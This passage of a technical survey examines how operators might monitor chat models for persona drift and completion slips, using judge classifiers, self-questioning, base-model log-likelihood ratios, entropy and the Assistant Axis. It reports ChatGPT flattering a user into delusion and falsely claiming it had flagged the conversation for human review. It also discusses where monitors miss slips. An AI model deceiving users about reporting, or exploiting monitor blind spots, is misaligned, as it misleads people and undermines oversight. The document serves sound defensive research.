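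In a separate test that needed no judge, the researchers asked for a single shell command with no introduction or formatting, then checked whether the model had complied and how much it wrote. Four Claude models complied 18 to 53 percentage points less often after a real session. But length was a poor guide to drift. Opus 4.1, which had not drifted on the judge's scale, typically wrote 7 to 10 times as much after a real session as after filler, while Haiku 4.5, which had drifted the most of the four, wrote less than three times as much.

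An operator who detects this kind of drift can try a reminder. The researchers inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens that described the model as an AI assistant without preferences and included one correctly formatted command. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91. Similar exchanges about unrelated matters, such as converting units, raised it less, to between 1.90 and 2.16. However, the comparison favours the reminder because it instructs the model to disclaim preferences, and the judge gives disclaimers higher scores.

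### Classifiers and judge models

A classifier or judge model can look for behaviour that word counts would miss. It receives a reply or a whole conversation, along with a question such as whether the assistant is agreeing uncritically, and returns a label or a score. With a large judge, each check requires another model call, which takes more compute when the conversation is long.

The best-known use of such classifiers on a real conversation came months too late to help the user. In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading Allan Brooks that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reported that safety classifiers OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab and released publicly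 in March 2025 repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that more than 85% of 200 sampled ChatGPT messages showed "unwavering agreement". Futurism adds that more than 90% affirmed the user's "uniqueness".

There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI saw such flags during the conversation. The company had called its work with MIT a first step, without committing to use the classifiers, and Futurism noted that it had not said whether it was using them. Brooks reported the conversation to OpenAI's support team himself, and the team replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT called him. People also need time to read the flags, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the messages it had to review.

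The high flag rates are hard to interpret without the same figures for ordinary conversations. A polite assistant often agrees with its users, and a classifier that flagged half of all normal messages would be useless on single replies, though it might still work on long runs of them. Brooks's case also may not have been a slip, because ChatGPT may have been playing its usual character, only more flattering than usual. If it was a slip, it was persona drift, because ChatGPT kept conversing throughout.

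Running a judge several times can make its verdicts steadier. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a general-purpose model that evaluates the whole dialogue five times, with three settings for how readily those evaluations trigger an alarm. The test used only 30 dialogues, all written by Claude. In some, the judge detected an unhealthy attachment from the user's first message, before the chat model had replied, so the alarm could only be about the user.

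Repeated votes from one judge don't remove that judge's bias. When Ding and colleagues had both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 score 190 answers, the two gave the same score 61% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Five judges from different model families disagreed on whether Claude Sonnet 5 had drifted on average across the 57 sessions, with estimates ranging from 0.17 points of drift to 0.12 points in the other direction.

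They agreed better on comparisons. All five rated Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 as drifting more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. For a live monitor, a change in one judge's scores over a conversation is therefore probably more reliable than any single score. With only five answers in each condition, the two judges disagreed about whether Haiku 4.5 had drifted, but with 125 they agreed that it had.

Judges can look for either kind of slip. The AuditBench classifier found completion slips, while the judges in this section looked for changes in how an assistant treats its user or talks about itself. Ding and colleagues showed their judge only the question and the answer, so it could not have recognized role-play that someone had requested.

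### Asking the model itself

Another method is to ask the chat model whether it is still acting as the assistant. The model must process the conversation again with the question added, preferably on a copy so that the question doesn't disturb the user.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) rules out asking a model to describe itself after further training has changed it, because the changed parameters also produce the description. This objection is weaker within a single chat, where the parameters stay the same, but the conversation that caused the drift is still in the model's input when it answers. Showing the reply to a fresh copy of the model avoids this problem, although the copy is then just another judge.

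The closest experimental evidence concerns text that researchers wrote and presented as a model's own. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models trivial questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. They then inserted text into the model's turn that argued for the other choice, and afterwards asked the model whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

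Claude Opus 4.5 spotted between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never disowned text it had written. The most effective questioning raised the rate to 95% for text inserted into its private reasoning. But the model often corrected course without realizing, or at least reporting, that anything was wrong. In 28% of the tests with a made-up earlier answer, it went back to its own preference but still said the inserted answer was its own.

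Opus 4.5 did much better when the inserted turns showed it doing something seriously harmful, disowning 88% of those transcripts. But Wang and colleagues had no real examples of the model behaving this way for comparison, so the false-positive rate is unknown. It could be high for some models. In a set of programming transcripts, the later Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. The models were asked directly in all these tests, and a monitor that waited for the model to object unprompted would probably catch fewer cases.

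Inserted text is also an imperfect substitute for a real slip. After a real slip, the model did write the words, so answering honestly that it wrote them would raise no alarm. It would be better to ask the model whether the text fits the assistant's character, which might help detect persona drift. The recorded cases of completion slips are discouraging, because Claude repeatedly attributed its own invented text to the user.

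Brooks's conversation also shows that a model can falsely claim to have reported a problem. When he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened, it replied that it had manually flagged the conversation, and later said that the case was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither flag a conversation for review nor see whether an automatic system had flagged it. Operators who want a model to report its own slips have to give it a working reporting function and count only reports made through it.

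## Comparing the chat model's token probabilities with its base model's

An operator who has both a chat model and its base can look for completion slips by running the base model over the same conversation and comparing the probabilities the two models assign to each token of the reply. This method needs no examples of past slips and no judge. The mathematics is simple, but there is little evidence that the method would catch real slips, and most of that evidence is indirect.

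### The log-likelihood ratio

Let *p*(*y*) be the chat model's probability for the token *y* that it has just generated, and *q*(*y*) the base model's probability for the same token after the same text. The log-likelihood ratio of the token is

*r* = log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)

With natural logarithms, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the chat model and 0.2 under the base model scores log 3, or about 1.10. A token with a probability of 0.9 under both scores 0, and a token that is more likely under the base model scores below 0.

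One score says little, but the average has a useful meaning. Software picks each possible token *v* with probability *p*(*v*), so the expected score is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) [log *p*(*v*) − log *q*(*v*)]

with the sum running over all tokens. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative. For any positive number *z*, log *z* is at most *z* − 1, so −*D* = Σ *p* log(*q*/*p*) is at most Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p*, which is at most 0. It equals 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

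Suppose the only possible tokens are "Yes" and "No". The chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.5 each. "Yes" scores 0.59 and "No" scores −1.61, so the expected score is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37. A single token can score below zero, but the average over many tokens should not.

The average of *r* over a reply therefore estimates how much the chat model differs from its base model while writing that reply. The relationship holds exactly only if *p* is the distribution the software samples from, including the effect of any setting that favours likely tokens.

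During a completion slip, the chat model's predictions should move towards the base model's, so the average should fall towards zero. It should not stay below zero, because *p* comes from the same model that has slipped. The monitor must therefore distinguish a small positive average from zero, which can take many tokens.

There is no such prediction for persona drift. A chat model that has started to speak as a retired accountant may differ from its base model in token probabilities as much as it did when it spoke as the assistant.

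### Windows and running sums

The simplest live monitor averages the last *w* scores and raises an alarm when the average falls below a threshold. A small *w* makes the average respond quickly but also makes it noisy, while a large *w* dilutes a brief slip with the normal tokens around it.

A running sum avoids choosing a window. The usual version is the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work by Page in 1954 and recommends as a way to trade false alarms against delay. Here it would be

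*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k* − *r*ₜ)

starting from *S*₀ = 0, with an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The operator sets *k* between the average score of normal text and the average expected in a slip. Each token that scores below *k* raises the sum and each token that scores above it lowers the sum. The sum cannot go below zero, so a long normal stretch builds up no credit that could hide a later slip.

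The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the model answers in six tokens, then slips out of its persona and adds another question. The window is four tokens long with a threshold of 0.1, *k* is 0.3 and *h* is 1.1.

| Position | Token | *r* | Average of last four | Running sum *S* |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Boil | 2.1 | – | 0.0 |
| 2 | it | 0.6 | – | 0.0 |
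| 3 | for | 0.0 | – | 0.3 |
| 4 | nine | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| 5 | minutes | 0.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 6 | . | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| 7 | How | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 8 | long | −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| 9 | to | 0.0 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| 10 | boil | 0.1 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
| 11 | rice | −0.1 | −0.05 | 1.6 |
| 12 | ? | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.8 |

Both monitors raise the alarm at position 10, four tokens into the slip. The running sum also estimates where the slip began, because it was last at zero at position 6. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the same rule to find where an attacker's text starts inside a prompt. An operator could use the rule on a reply to decide how much to delete.

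A trained network can produce the scores instead of a formula. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) trains a small network to produce the score for a CUSUM-like monitor, which runs inside a single reply to find where a model starts inventing facts. Anyone with enough labelled examples could do the same for slips, but the log-likelihood ratio is attractive because it doesn't need labelled examples.

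### How few tokens post-training changes

The invented scores make the method look better than it is, because in real replies most tokens score close to zero even when nothing is wrong. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most likely token, then looked up where each token ranked among the base model's predictions. On average, the token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. For three pairs of small models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, only about 5–7% of tokens fell outside the top three.

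Those few tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "Thank", "cannot" and "Remember". Factual words rarely shifted. In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were also the base model's most probable tokens.

The shift also fades as a reply goes on. Once the reply has opened in the assistant's style, the base model can predict much of the rest. Lin and colleagues found that KL divergence was highest over the first tokens and then declined, while the base model's probability for the chat model's chosen token rose, in some cases to nearly 1.

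Even in a normal reply, a monitor would probably see a stretch of text with no shifted tokens. If 6% of tokens were shifted, at random positions, roughly one in 22 stretches of 50 tokens would contain none, which is about one stretch in a 1,000-token reply. Since the shifted tokens cluster near the start, the later part of a real reply would have more of these stretches.

The score is a little more useful than these counts suggest, because a token can rank first under both models and still have different probabilities. If the chat model gives its first choice 0.95 and the base model gives the same token 0.40, the score is 0.87. Post-training generally raises the probability of a model's first choice, so many of the tokens that Lin and colleagues counted as unshifted would still add to the average.

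Newer kinds of training can change the probabilities even less. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems with checkable answers. In the models' mathematics answers, there was almost no divergence at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. The probabilities of numerals and operators barely shifted. Supervised training on example answers, which chat models usually also receive, changed many more positions.

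In that comparison, divergence also rose slightly at the end of answers, where the model formats its conclusion and stops. If a model instead continues by writing the user's next message, the error begins at this point, so a monitor might give these positions extra weight.

The gap between the two models also depends on the subject of the conversation. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its safety-trained model stayed far from the starting model throughout replies to safety questions, but very close to it on general ones. A threshold set on the safety questions would therefore raise an alarm on nearly every reply to a general question.

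### Why facts, code and quotations look like slips

The chat model's probability can never exceed 1, so a token's score can never exceed −log *q*(*y*). If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.95, its score is at most 0.05, even in a normal reply. Dates, closing brackets and the next word of a famous speech are all similarly predictable. A coding assistant that outputs a standard sorting function, or a tutor that recites a poem on request, will therefore produce long runs of near-zero scores.

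One remedy would be to ignore tokens that any competent model could predict. In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) studied how a small chat model could guide a large base model, and found that chat and base models disagree mostly where the base model is unsure. Positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 made up only 11% of the total, but included more than 80% of the positions where the chat model's choice fell outside the base model's top three.

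A monitor could average *r* over those uncertain positions alone. When the base model has many plausible options and the chat model spreads its probability over them in the same way, the agreement is evidence that the persona has slipped. Agreement that "4" follows "2 + 2 =" is uninformative, because both models would predict it anyway. Using only uncertain positions would slow detection, since they make up 11% of the text and collecting 50 useful scores would take about 450 tokens.

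That would be too slow for the slips in Claude Code, where an invented instruction to deploy an article was only a sentence long. A few tokens can also change the rest of a reply without moving its average much. *Sparse but Critical* found that replacing a small fraction of a trained model's tokens with the base model's choices lowered its performance on mathematics to the base model's level.

### Models that revert towards their base

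Research on emergent misalignment provides some evidence that a misbehaving chat model can resemble its base model. In emergent misalignment, further training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B base model, the chat model, and the chat model after further training on code with security holes. Giordani measured the probabilities each model assigned to an answer in which an AI wishes it could kill people who are dangerous to it. The chat model assigned this text a much lower probability than the base model did, while the insecure-code model's probabilities were close to the base model's. Giordani concluded that the further training had worn away the effects of post-training and brought back older behaviour.

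The appendix complicates this reading. Giordani repeated the measurement on nine datasets, some harmful and some harmless, with 400 examples from each. These are the average log probabilities of whole answers for two of them:

| Answers | Chat model | Base model | Insecure-code model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless answers to factual questions | −77.5 | −43.1 | −33.9 |
| Answers that help with harmful requests | −235.3 | −171.2 | −164.7 |

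The insecure-code model is much closer to the base model than to the chat model in both rows. The pattern was similar across the datasets, and Giordani found no significant difference between harmful and harmless ones. So the measurement detects a general loss of chat-model habits, as a slip detector must, but it doesn't indicate whether the text is dangerous.

In both rows, the chat model's figure is lower than the base model's, by 34 and 64. The difference can be negative because Giordani scored fixed answers, while the proof that KL divergence is never negative covers only text sampled from the chat model. A chat model that puts most of its probability on its own phrasing gives a low probability to someone else's. A live monitor should therefore leave out any text that the operator's software has inserted into the reply.

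Training had also changed Giordani's model permanently. A slip happens within one conversation while the parameters stay the same, so the chat model's probabilities may not move towards the base model's in the same way.

### Entropy, which needs no second model

Post-training also changes something that an operator can measure with the chat model alone. The entropy of a prediction is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

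The entropy of the next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Chat models usually have lower entropy than base models, so a rise in entropy could be a sign of a completion slip.

Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, compared the token entropy of the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B by having each write 100 short passages about the head of a startup. The average entropy per token was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 bits for the chat model. Mohammadi used only the five most likely tokens at each step, so an API that returns probabilities for a few tokens per step could supply enough data for a similar measure.

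Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, converted average entropy into a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Post-training reduced the branching factor two- to fivefold overall in the Llama models they tested. At the start of a reply the reduction could be tenfold, in one case from 12 to 1.2.

This suggests that entropy and the log-likelihood ratio would work best on slips that begin at the first token, as in the Claude Opus 5 glitch. A chat model that is working normally has only one or two ways to open a typical reply, whereas the glitch produced many kinds of document from the same input. A slip that starts late in a long answer would be harder to detect. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor usually falls as a reply continues in both base and chat models, so the gap between them narrows.

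Entropy can cause false alarms too. It is high when a request has many good answers, such as a short story or a list of baby names, and it rises for a while after an unexpected turn in the text, even when the model is behaving normally. Entropy can also miss slips completely. Some models fall into repetition, and a model stuck in a loop is almost certain of its next token, so a monitor that treats high entropy as the warning sign would rate it as unusually healthy.

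Comparing each chosen token's log probability with the average that the model's own entropy predicts is a poor way to detect a slip. As *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out, the expected log probability of a sampled token is exactly −*H*, so the difference averages zero whether the model is answering a question or inventing a web page. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on artificial token sequences and found that it raised an alarm on 63% of healthy sequences and caught only 42% of confident loops. The test was built to expose this weakness, so the percentages would not carry over to real traffic, but the zero average would. A monitor has to use the level of entropy or a comparison with a second model instead.

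### What to show the base model

The definition of *q* doesn't specify what text the base model should receive. The chat model's input includes role markers that may have been rare in the base model's training data. Giving both models exactly the same tokens seems fairest, but the base model could then predict poorly for reasons unrelated to the assistant persona, which would raise the scores.

The operator could instead rewrite the conversation as a plain transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant", but base models are good at imitating an assistant. Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three well-written sample answers, with no further training. In their evaluation, the strongest base models matched or beat the chat versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B. An ordinary conversation supplies similar samples, because each good reply serves as an example for the next.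 The normal score would therefore shrink as the conversation grew, so a threshold set on first replies would produce more and more false alarms.

The imitation can be surprisingly detailed. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told the chat version of Olmo 3 7B to hold a secret intention, such as a desire to harm the user, without acting on it. The base version then scored the likelihood of each answer twice, once after a description of an assistant with that intention and once after a neutral description. The log-likelihood ratio separated the secretly harmful model's answers from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.94, even though Amram had filtered out every answer that looked suspicious. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance at telling them apart.

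That result required adding 30 answers together, because evidence from a few sentences is weak even when the method works. In another of Amram's tests, which compared number sequences from a model told to love owls with those from a model told to love trains, a single sequence gave 0.62 and 30 sequences combined gave 0.96.

Amram's approach might help detect persona drift, which comparing the chat model with its base does little to reveal. An operator could check whether a reply is more likely after a description of the default assistant or after one of another character, such as an embittered accountant. But the operator would first have to guess which other character to describe. Amram also compared models that had different instructions from the start, and did not test one that changed partway through a conversation.

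### Tests on related problems

No recent preprint appears to test the log-likelihood ratio as a live detector of slips, though a developer with access to both models could have done so privately. Tests on related problems have had quite varied results.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the ratio to recognize text unlike a specialized model's training data. They chose it because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test between two known distributions catches more cases at the same false-positive rate. With a Llama 2 model further trained on newsgroup posts, the ratio separated those posts from film reviews almost perfectly. Without the base model for comparison, the specialized model's probability ranked the two almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.008.

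Zhang and colleagues also applied the ratio to text written by a model. They asked a mathematics model ordinary questions, such as whether the United States has nuclear power plants, and it replied with pointless arithmetic. Scoring the question and answer together helped identify questions outside the model's specialty. This resembles slip detection in form, but the mathematics model was failing at something it had not learned to do, whereas a slipping chat model fails at its normal job.

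Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, used a chat model and its base to tell AI-written text from human writing. They scored the finished text without any prompt. With the small Llama 3.2 1B pair, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 on the main tests, even though the text came from other models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant. With Qwen2.5 pairs it was only 0.75 to 0.79. The choice of pair evidently matters, but a larger pair from the same family was no better.

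Liu and colleagues added up the scores instead of averaging them, so the best threshold changed with the length of the text. Using a fixed-length window avoids this. A more serious problem is that they were detecting the style of a chat model, and the invented users in the Opus 5 glitch also wrote in that style.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which questions a new version of a model would get wrong after the old version had got them right. They studied ordinary mistakes rather than persona slips, but their candidate signals included KL divergence and the change in a reply's likelihood between the two versions. These comparisons helped most often on harder mathematics and on code, while the new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. No signal was best for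 every pair of versions, and combining several rarely helped. An operator should therefore expect to recheck a slip detector after every model update, and separately for each kind of work.

### Running a second model

The base model has to process every token that the chat model writes. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) lists a similar method, CleanGen, as needing twice the GPU capacity. CleanGen compares a model's token probabilities with those of a reference model to block behaviour that an attacker has hidden in the model. A slip monitor could save some computation, because the base model only scores tokens that already exist and can process a batch of them at once. It would still need enough memory to hold a second model, and larger batches would delay the alarm.

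The two models must also divide text into tokens the same way. A chat model and its own base usually do, apart from the role markers, but a smaller or older model used in place of the base may not.

The larger obstacle for most users is getting access to both models' token probabilities. Only a model's developer, or someone running an open-weight model whose base model is also public, can use the full method.

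Everyone else could score the finished text with a pair of small open models, as Liu and colleagues did with writing from closed models. Amram likewise found that a Qwen base model could read some of the hidden signals in Olmo's answers. But such a substitute measures only whether the words look like an assistant's. It doesn't show what the closed model was predicting when it wrote them, which was the reason for comparing probabilities.

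## The Assistant Axis: measuring distance from the default persona

An operator who can read a chat model's activations can use them to measure how far the model has drifted from its default persona. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues described a direction in activation space that runs from the average of many role-played characters to the default assistant, and named it the Assistant Axis. A reply's projection onto this axis is high when the model answers as usual and tends to fall when it speaks as someone else. Computing the projection takes one dot product per token and doesn't require a second model or a judge.

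### Building the axis

The researchers used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they used five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) to have the model play it. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 replies per role.

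The default assistant answered the same 240 questions five times. Four times it had an instruction to behave normally, such as "Respond as yourself", and once it had no system prompt.

Models don't always play the role they are given, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini sort the replies into full, partial and no role-play. They discarded the replies with no role-play. For each role, they averaged the activations over all tokens of the full role-play replies to get one role vector, and did the same for the partial ones. Each vector required at least ten replies, and a role such as the robot could have both. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

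In a principal component analysis of these vectors, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance, depending on the model. The first component was very similar in all three models, with roles such as bard, ghost and bohemian towards one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant towards the other. The default assistant was near one end of this component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine components, it was closer to the middle, at least 27% of the way in.

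The first component would therefore serve as a measure of how assistant-like a character is, but nothing guarantees that it has this meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B it did not, because the default assistant did not fall at either end. Lu and colleagues recommend a direct calculation instead:

*v* = *d* − *m*

Here *d* is the average activation of the default assistant, and *m* is the average of all the role vectors from full role-play. Dividing *v* by its length gives the unit vector *u* for projections. At the middle layer of the three main models, *u* had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component.

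Every role vector has equal weight in *m*, so the axis depends somewhat on which roles are on the list. Adding fifty more ghost roles, for example, would change the direction of the axis. The researchers acknowledge that their list is probably incomplete.

The researchers also checked that the direction affects behaviour. When they told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that it was a language model developed in China. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Harder pushes often produced mystical, theatrical prose, whatever the question. So position along the axis partly determines which character speaks, and the axis isn't just a by-product of the role prompts.

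### From activations to an alarm

As an example with invented numbers, suppose activations have only two components, the default assistant averages (7, 5), and there are three roles: a teacher at (8, 4), a pirate at (3, 0) and a ghost at (1, −1). The roles average (4, 1), so the axis is (7, 5) − (4, 1) = (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Character | Average activation | Projection |
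|---|---:|---:|
| Default assistant | (7, 5) | 8.2 |
| Teacher | (8, 4) | 8.0 |
| Pirate | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| Ghost | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

The model now writes a reply of four tokens, with activations (5, 4), (6, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Their projections are 6.2, 6.0, 5.2 and 6.6, which average 6.0. If the operator has recorded many ordinary replies and found that 99% score above 7.0, this reply is outside the normal range and triggers an alarm. Averaging the activations first and then projecting gives the same result, so the software can keep a running total and update the average after every token.

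A projection measures distance in only one direction, and some characters are close to the assistant in that direction, so the teacher would not trigger an alarm. In Llama 3.3 70B, the teacher was among the five roles most similar to the default assistant. Lu and colleagues also included the accountant among the 50 roles near the assistant end that they picked for one of their steering tests. The embittered former accountant in the tax example might therefore be hard to detect, although the bitterness could lower the projection.

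A single token's reading is noisy, so readings need to be averaged over multiple tokens. In 18,777 ordinary chat replies, the components that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the reply's topic and sentence structure. But averaging over a whole reply dilutes a short slip, so the moving window or running sum from the previous section would work better.

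Lu and colleagues mention live monitoring only as a possible use, and they do not report a detection rate or a false-positive rate for it. Their only cut-off is for activation capping, which corrects the model instead of raising an alarm. That cut-off is close to the average reading of a normal assistant reply, so an operator who used it as an alarm threshold might flag about half of all normal replies. Anthropic is more confident in its summary of the research, saying that monitoring the axis can detect when a model begins to drift. Readers can watch the projections change in a public demonstration on the website Neuronpedia.

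### Which subjects lower the reading

The role prompts show that the axis responds when a model is asked to play a character. To find out what happens without such a request, the researchers simulated conversations in which Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 played the user. The conversations covered four subjects, which were coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each subject, the researchers invented five users, such as a perfectionist graduate student who writes late at night when no therapist is available, and gave each user 20 topics. Each pairing of a chat model with a model playing the user therefore produced 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. The chat model had no system prompt.

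In coding and writing conversations, the average reading generally stayed within the assistant's range. It ended much lower in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI's nature. This pattern held for all three chat models with all three simulated users, although Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the users wanted particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations. The coding result covers at most 15 turns, and Ding and colleagues found changes in wording in much longer sessions.

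These results are averages over many conversations at each turn, so they show that the subject affects the typical reading, but not how many individual conversations would cross an alarm threshold. A lower reading isn't necessarily a slip, since a model that responds gently to someone's grief may be doing what its developers want and still score lower than one that is fixing a script. The operator of a counselling service would need to set the normal range from good counselling conversations, or the monitor would mostly detect that people were talking about their feelings.

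The simulated users may also have exaggerated the drift. Lu and colleagues told them that the purpose of the role-play was "evoking interesting persona behavior" and instructed them not to be polite. People checked that all the transcripts read naturally, and using three different simulators reduced the risk that the result came from the tendencies of one model. The instructions were the same for every subject, so they don't easily explain why therapy and coding differed, but they could have increased drift overall. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with human users.

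### How much depends on the latest message

The researchers next tested whether a user's message could predict the position of the model's reply on the axis, as measured by its projection. For each chat model, they embedded about 15,000 user messages and fitted a linear regression to predict the projection of the reply that followed. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the reply's position, but only 0.10 for the change from the previous reply.

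The reading stayed high when users asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice. It was low after they pressed the model about its own nature, confided something painful or asked for a particular author's voice. One of Anthropic's examples of a message that leads to drift begins "Too clean, sounds like a tweet" and asks for something more personal. This is an ordinary request to a writing assistant, so a monitor that raised an alarm each time would soon annoy its operator.

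Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, one practical question may be enough to bring a drifting model back to the assistant persona, and an alarm on one reply is weak evidence that the next reply will also drift.

The low figure for changes is weaker evidence for this than it seems. If therapy conversations always stayed near 4 and coding conversations near 8, with small random movements from reply to reply, a message would predict the position well because it reveals the subject, but it could not predict the random movements. R² would then be high for position and low for change even if earlier replies strongly influenced later ones. The latest message also partly reflects the earlier conversation, as Lu and colleagues note, because the simulated user is reacting to what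 the model has just written. A slow build-up over many turns therefore remains possible.

The regression suggests an improvement that the paper does not test. Much of the reading can be predicted from the user's message, so a monitor could raise an alarm only when the actual reading is well below the prediction. Between 23% and 47% of the variation would remain after this correction. A request for a melancholy poem would lower both the expected and actual readings and raise no alarm, whereas a melancholy answer to a question about train times would still raise one. However, the correction could hide harmful drift that reliably follows a certain kind of message, such as a distressed one.

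### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Drift matters more if some of the other characters are harmful. To test this, the researchers combined the 275 roles with 10 innocent questions, producing 2,750 opening exchanges. They followed each exchange with each of 440 harmful requests, one per conversation, on topics such as ransomware attacks, and recorded how often the resulting 1.21 million answers were harmful.

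The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often harmful answers followed. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation (the square of the correlation). Much of the rest must depend on which character the model was playing. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

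Replies near the assistant end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful answers. A low score is less informative, at least in this experiment, because the model could be playing a demon, but also an angel or a bard, which may be harmless. An operator could use the axis as a first check that takes little compute, and send only low-scoring replies to a judge model that reads what the character is saying.

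But the model had been told to play all of these characters, and the role prompt was still in its input when the harmful request arrived. An instruction to be a demon could lower the first reading and separately cause the harmful answers. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a model that drifts unprompted in a conversation about grief will become equally willing to help with ransomware. The researchers' case studies, in which drifting models encouraged delusions or self-harm, are closer to what a monitor would face, but they are individual examples and don't show how often this happens.

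The type of harm also differs, because the test measured compliance with plainly harmful requests, whereas ChatGPT harmed Allan Brooks through agreement and flattery. A monitor for conversations like his would need to be tested on them separately.

### The axis in base models

Part of this direction seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-played replies through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis on its activations. The first three principal components closely matched the chat model's, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The default assistant's replies again fell at one end of the first component.

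The researchers then used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" and collected 400 completions of each opening at every steering strength. Steering towards the assistant end produced more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The speakers also became friendlier and kinder. In Gemma they were less anxious and stubborn but also less outgoing, and in Llama they were less creative and curious.

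The researchers infer that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that associations with being an AI come later. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training selects and refines a character the model could already write. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for similar directions for traits such as evil at checkpoints within pre-training. Its method requires a model that already writes fluently, so it cannot show how early such directions form.

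Lu and colleagues report no tests of completion slips, but their result for base models is relevant. The base version of Gemma only processed replies that another model had written, yet its activations still separated the characters. The projection seems to depend largely on what sort of person the text sounds like, and much less on whether the model is behaving as a chat model. If so, the projection during a completion slip would depend on the document. In Gemma, engineers, analysts and researchers were near the assistant end of the first component, so an invented technical specification like those from the Claude Opus 5 glitch might look normal, while a story about a mapmaker might look like drift. If a model wrote the user's next message, it could look normal or like drift, depending on how the invented user talked.

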